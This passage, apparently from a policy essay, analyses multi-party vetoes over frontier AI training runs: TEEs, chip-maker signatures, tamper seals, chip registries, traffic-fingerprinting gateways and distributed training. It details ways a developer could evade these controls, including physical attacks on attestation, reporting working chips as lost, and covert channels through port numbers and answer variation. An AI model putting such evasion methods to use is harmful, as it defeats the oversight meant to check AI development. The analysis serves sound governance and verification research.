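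Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting vetoes. They suggest that if AI development could affect all of humanity, it may be reasonable to require the consent of every major stakeholder. This would be more practical if separate chips handled research and customer services, because a veto could then stop research without disrupting services people rely on. The need for consent is a fairly good argument for giving a veto to a major state, but a poor one for giving it to an audit firm or a competitor, which can't claim to speak for the public.

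Delays to security fixes are a more practical problem. Even a 4-of-5 rule fails about one time in 44 on the illustrative numbers, and a real vote could take longer if the voters want to read the code. When Buterin heard the same objection to the 6-of-8 rule, he proposed letting any one council member delay withdrawals for a week or two to give the others time to respond.

On a cluster, the voters could pause the run while they reviewed the patch, and let it resume only once four had approved. That would remove the weak 3-of-5 route. But pausing doesn't always make a system safe, since an attacker may already be inside. It is also expensive, and a two-week pause would make a 90-day run about 16% longer. The developer might accept a pause for a serious hole in the core software but would reasonably object to one for every minor bug, so somebody would have to define "serious" in advance.

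The temptation to hold a training run hostage grows as the run goes on. After two months of computing, a developer might agree to almost any demand to avoid losing the work, even one unrelated to safety, such as building its next data centre in a particular country. Requiring only a majority to extend the run helps, because no single voter could then carry out the threat. The voters could also agree before the run starts which evaluation results would let it continue, and publish their reasons if they refuse an extension. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) makes a similar proposal for deployment, in which stakeholders agree on measurable criteria, with binding targets that a finished AI system must meet first.

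Such commitments cause a problem if a model shows a dangerous ability that nobody anticipated. A voter who has promised to judge the model only by the agreed criteria would have to break the promise or approve the extension against its own judgement. An exception for unexpected dangers seems necessary, though a dishonest voter could use it as an excuse. Aarne and Petrie also note that some people would welcome this kind of leverage, because a group of approvers could use it to demand higher safety standards or a fairer share of AI's benefits.

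The voters also need information that the developer wants to protect, and each additional voter is another possible source of leaks. According to Sastry and colleagues, some of the details a regulator might ask for are so sensitive that AI companies show them only to a select group of their own employees.

The voters could avoid seeing most of these details by approving a test instead of inspecting the result. They might agree that training stops if a model exceeds a certain score on an evaluation, and they would learn from the hardware only whether the model had passed. Ansari lists other claims that TEEs might eventually prove, such as that a run did not use a prohibited dataset or exceed a computing limit, but also cites Heim and colleagues' assessment that detailed checks are not yet possible without looking at the customer's code or data. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient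 for this purpose. He suggested running the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, though somebody would have to govern that cluster too.

For now, the voters would probably have to appoint an expert to read the code under a confidentiality agreement and report to them. This would keep the developer's secrets within a small group, but five voters relying on the same report would be making only one independent judgement. If they appointed two experts with different funders, a disagreement between the experts could serve as a warning, but the developer would have to trust both with its code.

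## What does owning the hardware let a developer do despite the vote?

Even if five well-informed voters reject a training run, the developer's staff still operate the data centre. They can open the servers, switch off the power, replace parts, lay cables and order more chips. A vote acts on device keys and code hashes, so it affects these activities only where the hardware is designed so that a rejection leaves it without a key or with an expired licence.

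### Powers that come with the building

With the hourly credentials described earlier, a vote would deal with each of the owner's powers roughly as follows:

| Owner's power | Possible misuse | Effect of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Altering a server by hand | Misses it |
| Power and cooling | Switching off machines to lose records or avoid a test | Reveals it within about an hour |
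| Repair | Returning an altered server to the cluster | Prevents it only if the alteration changes the attestation |
| Network | Connecting machines that the voters wanted kept apart | Prevents it if there is an interlock, otherwise misses it |
| Purchasing | Buying machines outside the scheme | Keeps them out of the governed cluster but misses their use elsewhere |
| Shutdown | Leaving the scheme altogether | Reveals it |

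The developer's physical access to the hardware is the most serious gap. A server with an altered circuit board may still attest to the right device identity and code, so the voters would need seals, sensors or inspectors to detect the alteration.

The outside voters would notice a power cut, because the servers would stop renewing their credentials, but they couldn't tell a deliberate cut from a failed pump. An outage can also destroy evidence. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the keys protecting a job on these GPUs disappear when someone resets the GPU. Any log kept only in protected memory would be lost, so the servers should send log entries to the ledger as they write them.

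Repairs give the developer an innocent reason to open machines. Meta's engineers estimate that 100,000 GPUs would have 80 failures a day, which comes to 7,200 over a 90-day run. Even if most need only a reboot, technicians would be handling servers every day. Honest repairs can also look like tampering. NVIDIA permanently switches off faulty memory channels in some Hopper GPUs so that customers don't have to return them. This changes the physical measurements that attestation checks, and NVIDIA had to tell customers that any resulting failures did not indicate a security vulnerability. A voting ledger could have locked these GPUs out, and the voters would have had to rely on NVIDIA's assurance to let them back in.

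The developer also decides how the machines are connected. Petrie and Aarne list secret changes to a cluster's layout among the threats to flexHEG, including extra devices that join two supposedly separate clusters. Unless an interlock encrypts the traffic, the voters have to rely on the developer's network diagram to know which machines are connected.

The voters can keep their ledger outside the developer's building. Its five nodes need very little space, and each voter could host one. The developer could still cut the connection, which would end the renewals, but it couldn't tamper with the machines that count the votes. This protects the decision better than the secrets, because the ledger still has to send keys to servers in the developer's building.

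Purchasing matters even for machines inside the scheme. If another company adds the guarantee processor after manufacture, somebody could divert accelerators before they receive one. Petrie and Aarne warn that retrofitted parts need extra supply-chain security. Putting the processor on the accelerator's own chip would make diversion harder. Machines that the developer buys and never declares are a problem for completeness, and no vote in the governed cluster applies to them.

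A shutdown is harmless if the voters wanted the run to stop. It becomes a problem when they want the machines to keep working, for example to finish an agreed safety test on a half-trained model. CCF's designers assume that operators won't shut the machines down deliberately, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's protection doesn't cover a host that cuts the power or the network. A developer with many business customers could also use the threat of a shutdown in bargaining, since the voters might get the blame for the disruption.

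### Why TEEs suit this case poorly

Chip companies designed TEEs mainly for people who rent computers. A hospital, for example, may want to process patient records on a cloud company's server without trusting the host's software. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA aims to prevent the host from reading or altering the code and data in a customer's virtual machine, and to protect against basic physical attacks. They list sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

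This division of labour makes sense for a rented machine. The customer owns the secrets and wants the TEE switched on. The host guards the building, has a reputation to protect and would gain little from attacking its own customers. When a developer runs its own governed cluster, the customer and the host are the same company. The TEE then has to protect the voters' interests against that company, which has a motive to extract the keys and unlimited time alone with the hardware.

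Research published in 2025 showed that people with physical access to a server could undermine attestation. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that the risks affect trusted execution environments from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA.

Intel responded that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection, but that an optional mode on its newer processors gives additional protection against some of them. When the researchers extended their work to later processors, Intel confirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its position had not changed. AMD took the same view, writing in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

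Intel also advised anyone who relies on an attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected. Owners can help by using certificates to show which machines they control. This is useful to a bank that rents from a large cloud company, because the bank can confirm that its server is in a guarded building. Voters who made the same check on a developer's own cluster would learn that it was guarded by the developer, the party their votes are meant to check.

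Every gate in the earlier design starts with an attestation, so if the developer could produce a false one, the ledger would give credentials and keys to machines running unapproved code. The ledger could limit the damage by accepting only device keys on the delivery list, and each key for only one server at a time. The developer could then use a key taken from one machine to impersonate only that machine.

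Petrie and Aarne had already concluded in April 2025 that software backed by TEEs was probably not secure against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access. They thought it might still be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. The later research doesn't refute this argument, but voters should now rely less on the difficulty of an attack and more on the chance that somebody would notice it.

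### The chip maker's signature

The voters also depend on NVIDIA, which may have no vote. NVIDIA fuses an identity key into each GPU, and at start-up the GPU loads firmware (the low-level code that controls the chip) only if NVIDIA has signed it. This stops a developer from loading its own firmware. Without these protections, the voters would have very little to rely on.

But it also gives NVIDIA more power than any voter. If the firmware checks the voters' licences, NVIDIA could sign another version that skips the check. It could issue a device-key certificate that misidentifies the machine. It could also refuse to sign a version that all the voters had approved. CCF's code-update loophole gave similar power to an operating member, but that member at least had to record its approval on the ledger.

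In the earlier illustration, with five independent voters and a 4-of-5 rule, a dishonest proposal had a 1 in 33,000 chance of passing. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chip maker signs dishonest firmware, because of a bribe, a stolen key or government pressure, the combined risk rises to about 1 in 970. Adding more voters would hardly reduce that risk, because almost all of it comes from the chip maker.

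Chip makers also decide which weaknesses to fix. Besides the problem it left unfixed, AMD learned of another that could let an attacker with physical access run their own code on its security processor. AMD called this outside its threat model too, but still released firmware fixes as an extra layer of defence, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. There may have been good engineering reasons for treating the two differently, but voters on a training cluster would have had no say in either decision.

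A chip maker might not want to help. NVIDIA says its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and calls hard-coded, single-point controls a bad idea in all cases. It objects partly to controls that could disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. A licence that needs four of five signatures isn't a single-point control, and the buyer would have accepted it at the time of sale. But NVIDIA would probably still have to write or sign the firmware, and its statement suggests it might be reluctant.

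But NVIDIA may have some commercial interest in knowing more about how customers use its chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that customers have connected large numbers of its gaming GPUs to train AI, against its terms of service. Knowing more could help NVIDIA enforce those terms.

Some developers design their own chips. Google trains its models on its own TPUs, so on a Google cluster the developer, operator and chip designer are one company. If Google also controls the TPUs' signing keys, outside voters would be checking Google with evidence that Google had certified.

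Open-source roots of trust are a partial remedy. A root of trust is the small component that a chip's other security checks depend on. Existing public designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra could be the basis for the open-source guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne want, but inspectors would still have to scan finished chips.

Petrie and Aarne offer further ways to avoid trusting one manufacturer:

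- The guarantee processor could be an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Auditors can read the configuration, and the chip's regular structure may make physical irregularities easier to spot.
- Each accelerator could have three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, with any two able to outvote the third. This adds parts that somebody could compromise, and a single bad one might be enough to sabotage the accelerator.
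- Everyone who monitors the manufacturing could publish their own list of genuine device keys. A key that appeared on only one list would need an explanation.

Three brands might still share a factory. O'Gara and colleagues describe a supply chain for advanced chips that depends heavily on TSMC for manufacturing, NVIDIA for design and a few equipment makers. But a small guarantee processor could probably use older technology, which more factories offer.

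None of these measures removes NVIDIA's control over the accelerator. They make that control less important if the interlock is a separate component, because the interlock can then block data from reaching the accelerator whatever firmware the accelerator runs.

### Seals, sensors and inspections

The two main forms of physical protection are tamper-evident enclosures, which show that somebody has opened them, and tamper-responding enclosures, which react immediately by deleting their keys or permanently disabling the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough when outsiders want to check what a machine has done. If a vote is meant to limit what the machine does next, they want a tamper response as well, because an owner could otherwise break the seal and keep using the machine.

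Engineers have decades of experience with enclosures for small security processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne thought states could probably compromise even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

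AI accelerators are harder to enclose because they give off so much heat. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so eight of them can produce almost 10 kilowatts. Cooling them requires holes for air or pipes for liquid, and either is a weak point in the enclosure wall. One of Petrie and Aarne's suggestions is to keep the coolant in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second liquid at the boundary.

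A larger enclosure is easier to design, because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. It could surround a whole rack or, at the extreme, the whole data centre. But the more accelerators it contains, the more often somebody will want to open it. At Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would be interrupted about once every seven weeks, although rebooting would fix many of these interruptions. The manufacturer could include spare accelerators so that the rack keeps working when a few fail. That is simpler in NVIDIA's racks, where central switches connect the GPUs, than in Google's grid of TPUs, where one failed chip complicates the routing.

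False alarms are a particular worry with tamper-responding enclosures. Some designs monitor temperature, so a cooling failure could set off enclosures across a whole hall. If they responded by destroying the accelerators, one accident might ruin thousands of them. Deleting the accelerators' keys seems a better first response, because the voters could inspect the machines and approve them again. Deletion works only if the accelerators are useless without the keys, as they would be under chip licences. The sensors also need a battery, because otherwise the developer could disable them by switching off the power.

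Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if leaders were strongly committed. If these rough figures are right, developers will probably not build elaborate enclosures unless a law or a serious scare pushes them to.

Seals and cameras are cheaper. Nuclear inspectors already use both, and data centres usually have cameras. The pictures would have to go to the voters as well as to the developer's security staff. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's machines without being noticed. They recommend using several kinds of protection together.

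Random inspection makes widespread tampering risky. Suppose the developer has altered 125 of the 12,500 servers in the earlier example, or 1%, and inspectors open 300 chosen at random. The chance that they miss every altered server is about 5%, assuming they recognise tampering when they see it. If only ten servers are altered, the chance of missing them all is 78%. Repeating the inspection every month with a fresh sample lowers that chance to about 5% after a year, but most training runs are much shorter than a year.

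The developer might also claim that the altered servers were lost or out for repair. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating company to limit itself to as many devices as it could plausibly report as unavailable. The voters could treat every missing server as a failed inspection once the total exceeds a small allowance.

How much hardware the developer has to alter depends on the gate. With weight keys, each server holds a key to the saved model, so altering one server might be enough to copy it. The core software could reduce this risk by giving each server only the key to its own part of the model. With network keys, a few compromised devices could carry results between separate clusters. Chip licences are the strongest in this respect, because the developer would have to defeat them on thousands of chips, and inspectors are good at finding tampering on that scale.

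### How determined is the developer?

Ansari argues against treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors who want to avoid licensing costs or reporting requirements would mostly look for weaknesses in software and rules, such as flaws in the licence check. Existing methods like signed firmware can in principle deal with these. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions could attack some chips physically. States have specialised laboratories and could defeat almost any single chip.

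But Ansari considers it economically implausible for even very capable attackers to do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. The protection therefore doesn't have to be perfect. Cheating should cost the first two tiers more than complying, and cheating by states should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on nuclear material.

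A frontier developer doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Its motives are commercial, but it has far more money and engineering talent than most non-state groups, and it has the chips in its own building. Petrie and Aarne's distinction between covert and overt adversaries may be more useful. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to avoid detection, and they include developers subject to domestic regulation in this group. Such a company has to worry about whistleblowers, so it could involve only a few trusted employees in the cheating.

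Their example is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped make technical changes that let cars incorrectly pass emissions tests. The case only partly supports the argument, since the company was eventually caught, but the case also shows that dozens of people can keep a technical secret for some time.

Tamper evidence is a reasonable standard for a covert adversary. It needs no self-destruct mechanism, tolerates accidents, and could be ready sooner. It does much less against a developer willing to be caught. If the company believed one finished model would give it a decisive lead, it might accept a fine for broken seals after the run. If its own government wanted the model, the company might not be fined. O'Gara and colleagues therefore call for more research on protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

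### When somebody else owns the machines

A developer that rents its cluster gives up most of the powers in the table at the start. The host's staff open the servers, make repairs, and run the power and network. TEEs make more sense here because the developer would need the host's help to tamper with the hardware. Intel's advice about physical protection also becomes useful if the voters trust the host.

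*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for companies that provide computing power: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. A company hosting the developer's cluster could enforce a vote without special chips. If the voters rejected a training run, the host could suspend the developer's account, disconnect some of the servers or decline to install new ones. Cloud companies already routinely restrict customers' access, and Ansari rates this method as currently deployable, so it could be in use years before flexHEG hardware.

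The host would be better at carrying out the voters' decisions than at checking every condition attached to them. Its usage records can show how large a job is, but not what data it trains on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A TEE could supply some of that evidence, so the host and the ledger would complement each other.

A refused developer might also move its training run to other hardware. Ansari notes that customers can switch to providers in less regulated countries, and that a host has no control over machines on the developer's own premises. Moving a frontier run would take time, since few companies have a suitable cluster sitting idle, but a developer that already used two hosts could do it faster.

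It would be hard to call Amazon or Google a neutral enforcer of a vote against an Anthropic training run, even if both behaved impeccably. Heim and colleagues cite Anthropic's partnerships with the two companies, along with OpenAI's with Microsoft, as examples of the close ties between AI companies and their hosts. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which also uses the chips each designs. If Amazon had to enforce the vote, it could lose rental income and see its investment fall in value. If the run used Amazon's own chips, Amazon would also have the chip maker's powers. Google would face the same losses, but it develops competing models, so it might gain from a delay.

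Competition authorities have looked into such ties for their own reasons. Heim and colleagues mention a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a UK Competition and Markets Authority investigation, both under way in early 2024.

Contracts can ease or worsen the conflict. Suppose a host earns $500 million a month from a developer. If the developer pays only for what it uses, enforcing a two-month refusal costs the host $1 billion. If the developer has to pay for the machines whether or not they are running, the host loses almost nothing. The contract would also have to let the host suspend service after a failed vote, or the developer could sue. These terms would protect the host's income but not the value of any shares it holds in the developer.

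A legal duty would help more. Heim and colleagues compare compute providers to airlines, which must refuse to carry some passengers, and to banks, which must act against illicit payments. Airlines and banks lose business by obeying these rules, but the law gives them a reason to obey anyway. Unlike an airline, which doesn't usually have a financial stake in its passengers, a compute provider may have invested heavily in the developer it hosts, and a regulator would probably have to watch such a provider more closely.

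They also want the rules to cover companies that supply their own computing power, so that a developer can't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. The legal duty would then fall on an owner-operator's own data-centre division, whose managers report to the same chief executive as the researchers who want the run.

The voters could instead ask for an outside firm to operate the doors and cameras and handle repairs in the developer's building. This would separate the owner from the operator without moving any machines, and the firm's technicians could break and replace seals under a procedure the voters had approved. The developer would still own the site and could order the firm to leave. If that order automatically revoked the credentials, the developer would have to choose between removing the firm and finishing the approved run.

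## How would outsiders know that no training happens on other machines?

An outside firm that guards one data centre can't tell the voters what the developer does in another. If the developer can train models there, it can get around even a perfect vote over the first cluster. The vote's value therefore depends on completeness, the assurance that no relevant training takes place outside the governed cluster.

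Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into two tasks. Outsiders must account for all the work in known data centres and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Both tasks cover only "large-scale" computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months, so outsiders can ignore individual gaming PCs. The paper is about states, but outsiders with votes over a single developer would face the same tasks.

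### One governed cluster and one ungoverned one

Suppose a training run needs 90 days on a governed cluster of 100,000 accelerators, which comes to 9 million accelerator-days. The voters refuse it, and the developer moves the run to an ungoverned cluster with the same kind of accelerator. If the run is equally efficient there, the result depends on the size of the ungoverned cluster:

| Ungoverned accelerators | Share of all accelerators under the vote | Time to finish the run | Delay |
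|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 90 days | None |
| 50,000 | 67% | 180 days | 90 days |
| 25,000 | 80% | 360 days | 270 days |
| 10,000 | 91% | 900 days | 810 days |
| 5,000 | 95% | 1,800 days | 1,710 days |

Suppose a training run takes 90 days on the accelerators under the vote, and these make up a share g of the developer's total. The same run would take 90 × g/(1 − g) days on the rest, and the delay is the time beyond the original 90 days. If a delay only matters once it reaches a year, the vote has to cover about 84% of the developer's accelerators. Each additional percent adds more delay than the one before, and going from 80% to 91% triples it, from 270 days to about 820.

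Ungoverned accelerators could be used for a refused run even if they are currently busy. The developer could move its customer services onto the governed cluster, where the voters would have no reason to object, and train on the machines this frees. It could also buy more accelerators. If the ungoverned cluster started with 10,000 accelerators and doubled every year, the run would take about 525 days, compared with 900 if the cluster didn't grow.

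Machines that aren't covered could finish smaller jobs much sooner. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. One percent of this run is 90,000 accelerator-days, which 5,000 accelerators would finish in 18 days. Covering 95% of the machines could therefore delay a new frontier model for years but hardly delay a modification of an old one if the developer has a readable copy.

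### Counting the chips

A chip registry would give every AI chip a unique identifier and record its owner and location from manufacture to disposal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how states might have to report the existence, location, specifications and identifiers of their cutting-edge AI chips, and of the machines that make them. States might also have to keep data-centre chips at a few kinds of site, except during transit for a limited time. Outsiders voting on one developer's training cluster would need the total number of chips across the whole company, including those in its subsidiaries and in any machines it rents.

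*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centres, which it argues would be difficult. Ansari rates chip registries as near-term and notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, so there are few places an uncounted advanced chip could come from.

Chips already in use would need a census, which Aarne and Petrie suggest basing on chip makers' sales records. They expect high coverage because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of these chips and already keep records for export controls. They doubt it could be perfect, partly because governments might get companies to falsify their records. They would also probably exempt gaming GPUs, even though the best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre GPUs, because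 a large company could hardly build a big cluster from them unnoticed.

A registry entry can also be out of date or false. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators use location checks to find stolen or missing chips. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. If the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the server, because light can't travel further than that and back in that time. Ansari rates a software version as near-term and cites an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years. But the operator of a secret data centre need not let its chips reply.

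### When chips go missing

Aarne and Petrie point out that a state can plausibly report diverted chips as lost as long as some chips really go missing. A developer could similarly report working chips as broken. Suppose it owns 500,000 accelerators and writes off 2% a year as beyond repair. If all the written-off accelerators still worked, it would gain 10,000 ungoverned accelerators a year.

The voters could make this excuse harder to use. Aarne and Petrie want owners to dispose of failed devices verifiably, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. They also suggest that each device log when it was on and off, and that the owner explain any gaps. If honest owners almost never lose chips, a developer that loses thousands would need to explain why.

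Their stronger reply is that the issuer could refuse to renew the licence of any chip that wasn't at its registered location. The voters would then only have to notice that a chip was missing, which is much easier than finding it. Aarne and Petrie think this kind of hardware enforcement could reduce or even eliminate the need to track who owns each device.

This is a good reply for chips that need licences and whose tamper protection holds. Even then, 10,000 missing accelerators with three-month licences could do about a tenth of the refused run before they stopped. The reply doesn't cover the large stock of chips that work without licences. Aarne and Petrie hope that owners could return some of these for retrofitting after the census, but any that escaped the census would keep working until they wore out.

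### Checking how machines are connected

A developer could also fail to report some of the machines in a building that the voters already know about. To prevent this, O'Gara and colleagues propose verifiable cluster configuration, a trustworthy record of which accelerators took part in a training run.

Operators already have management software that shows most of the cluster's layout, but a dishonest operator could alter its reports. A hardware check would be harder to falsify, although a network card or switch only has information about the devices connected directly to it. Network keys would help, because whoever issues them can tell which devices can work together. O'Gara and colleagues leave open which component should do the checking and how to combine device identities across manufacturers, so such a check is still at the design stage.

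A fixed set would slow the traffic that leaves a pod of chips. Ansari describes a proposal to limit this traffic to less than 1 gigabyte a second, but rates restrictions built into chips as speculative. Ansari also found no analysis of which limit would stop frontier training without harming other large-scale computing.

A limit of 1 gigabyte a second may be too generous. Suppose it applies to each chip in a pod of 72, and the pod holds a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each. Together, the chips could send a complete copy, 1,000 gigabytes, in about 14 seconds. That is far too slow to repeat after every training step, but the delay would hardly matter if the pods combined their results every half hour. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that data could go through the server's ordinary processor instead, though somewhat more slowly. Neither method covers a separate cluster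 of chips without these features.

### Power meters and inspectors

The largest training runs draw well above 100 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 80,000 households, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). Data centres already have meters, and infrared images can reveal the heat from undeclared ones, so Ansari rates coarse power monitoring as currently deployable. But power readings can't show whether a data centre is training AI or running a climate simulation, and no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

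A smaller cluster could be hard to spot on a large site. At 1,200 watts each, 10,000 accelerators would draw 12 megawatts before cooling. That is 2.4% of the total on a 500-megawatt campus, and the developer might attribute the extra power use to hot weather or higher customer demand.

Baker and colleagues propose a more precise version. Sensors would measure the power used by the AI servers, and auditors would use the readings to estimate how much computing the servers did. They would then rerun samples of the developer's declared work on a secure cluster and check that the declared jobs account for the estimated total. Any large remainder would suggest undeclared work. The method needs better sensors, tamper-proof enclosures for the servers and reliable models of how much power each job should use, none of which is ready.

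Physical inspections could start sooner. Ansari rates them as currently deployable, though they take a lot of labour and periodic visits leave gaps. Inspectors could count accelerators, compare them with the registry and look for unregistered clusters. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and requires continuous on-site verification at declared clusters. If the available methods can't give enough assurance, the treaty requires the chips to be switched off, and inspectors or other approved checks must keep confirming that they stay off. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than finding out what it is computing, but a developer would presumably fight hard against switching off machines that serve customers.

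Inspectors also need to know where to go. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for converted factories, front companies and unexplained new buildings on satellite images. Baker and colleagues add interviews and whistleblower programmes, which they consider relatively simple to set up. Their results would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal those people were. A hidden cluster of thousands of accelerators needs electricians and technicians as well as researchers, so asking insiders may be one of the better checks on a company.

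A company also usually wants to sell what it trains. Aarne and Petrie suggest matching every publicly available model to a verified training run, so that a developer couldn't release a secretly trained model without exposing the run behind it. They doubt that many companies would spend enormous sums on a model they could never release. The argument is weaker for a developer that expects to profit from using the model internally.

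### Recording what leaves the building

Another approach is to make it hard to take the results of secret work out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes recording a hash of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The paper calls the cluster's operator the Prover and the auditor the Verifier. In a voting scheme, the developer would be the Prover, and the voters or an expert working for them would be the Verifier.

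All outside connections would pass through a "Secure Gateway Device", which could consist of many units on a large site. The process would work as follows:

1. The Prover and the Verifier each supply a random-number generator. Both generators commit to their numbers before revealing them, and the device combines the two sets, so neither party can choose the result.
2. The device replaces parts of each data packet's header with these random numbers, because a sender could otherwise use them to carry a hidden message.
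3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between packets can't carry a message either.
4. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. The Prover keeps the contents.
5. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random. The Prover submits the matching records to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it gives the same hash.

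The second step deals with a surprisingly large leak through port numbers. Every internet connection has a port number, which the sender can usually choose. Somebody who chooses port 5000 for a zero and 5001 for a one can send one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second.

The last step doesn't need many random checks. If the Prover has misreported one record in every 1,000, then 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

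The design also avoids a weakness of TEEs, their dependence on a chip maker. Each party relies only on its own processors to protect its interests. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give each party a copy of the other's output, so the Prover can confirm that the Verifier receives only hashes, and the Verifier can confirm that the Prover's equipment hasn't altered them.

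Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, only simulated it in Python. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built packet-rewriting hardware that works at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. They also calculated that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce at most about 1,260 petabytes of output records a year. Hard drives to store these would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Nobody has tested the security of the whole system against an attacker.

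The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. Rounding differences can make the same model answer the same question slightly differently, so the secure facility has to tolerate some variation, and a dishonest Prover could hide data in it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, it would reach 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the Prover controls every answer and the cluster is fully busy. Software that gives exactly repeatable answers would reduce the leak, and some developers already use it.

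A more basic limitation for voters who have refused a training run is that the gateway only makes the results hard to remove and doesn't prevent the run itself. A developer could train the model secretly and use it inside the same building, for example to help design its next model, and the useful conclusions might fit in a few pages of text. Cankaya and colleagues accept that stopping this would need separate checks on how the accelerators spend their time. They leave hidden data centres out of scope.

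The gateway also has to be the only way out. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats physical security as a prerequisite. Monitors would continuously check who enters the building, what equipment they touch and whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals or sounds. Cankaya also warns that a hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, so the two parties would need to agree in advance how to investigate. Voters who revoked a run's credentials at the first mismatch would probably stop some honest runs.

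### Training across several sites

The example of one ungoverned cluster is too simple for developers that can spread a training run over several sites. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training if one organisation coordinates the sites, and decentralised training if many contributors supply machines without a central coordinator. A frontier developer that wanted to avoid a vote would most likely use distributed training, since it already has the staff and machines.

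Each site usually trains its own copy of the model, as the groups in Meta's cluster do, and the sites regularly combine their results. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, though neither company has published the distances between the sites. Newer algorithms reduce the communication needed between the copies, often by as much as a factor of 500.

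The evidence that frontier models can be trained over slow connections is weaker. By July 2025, start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. During one of these runs, INTELLECT-1, the machines combined their results only once every 38 minutes. The models scored worse than others of similar size and were about 200 times smaller than the 2-trillion-parameter model that Meta's engineers described in 2026. Ansari still gave 10 billion parameters as the scale reached in April 2026, although larger runs may have taken place by then. On this evidence, training over the ordinary internet had not come close to the frontier, although distributed training between a large developer's own sites has reached it.

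Twenty ungoverned clusters of 5,000 accelerators each might look harmless individually, but together they have as many accelerators as the governed cluster in the example. Even if slow connections wasted a fifth of their time, they would finish the refused run in about 113 days instead of 90. The voters would therefore have to count every accelerator available to the developer, including those in clusters too small to need a vote.

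Some of those accelerators might belong to cloud companies. A developer could divide a run among several companies so that none hosts a job large enough to report. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which the training of BLOOM, an earlier language model, could theoretically have been hidden as 58 separate jobs. Kryś and colleagues think cloud companies might detect this from how much data jobs exchange and with which addresses, but the companies would have to share their records.

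The traffic gateway could help at declared sites. Sending a 1,000-gigabyte copy of a model every 38 minutes takes about 3.5 gigabits a second, and the developer would have to explain that traffic when the Verifier challenged it. Traffic from a run that used only undeclared sites would not pass through a gateway.

Distributed training most weakens fixed sets, limits on cluster size and votes that withhold network keys, because all three assume that a frontier run needs one large, closely connected cluster. O'Gara and colleagues expect it to affect licences and location checks less. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new algorithms change where the computing can happen but don't reduce the amount a run needs. The refused run would still take at least 9 million accelerator-days, so even if it were split across twenty sites, voters could stop it through each chip's licence, though not through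 membership of one cluster.

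## Is a veto worth more than inspection without one?

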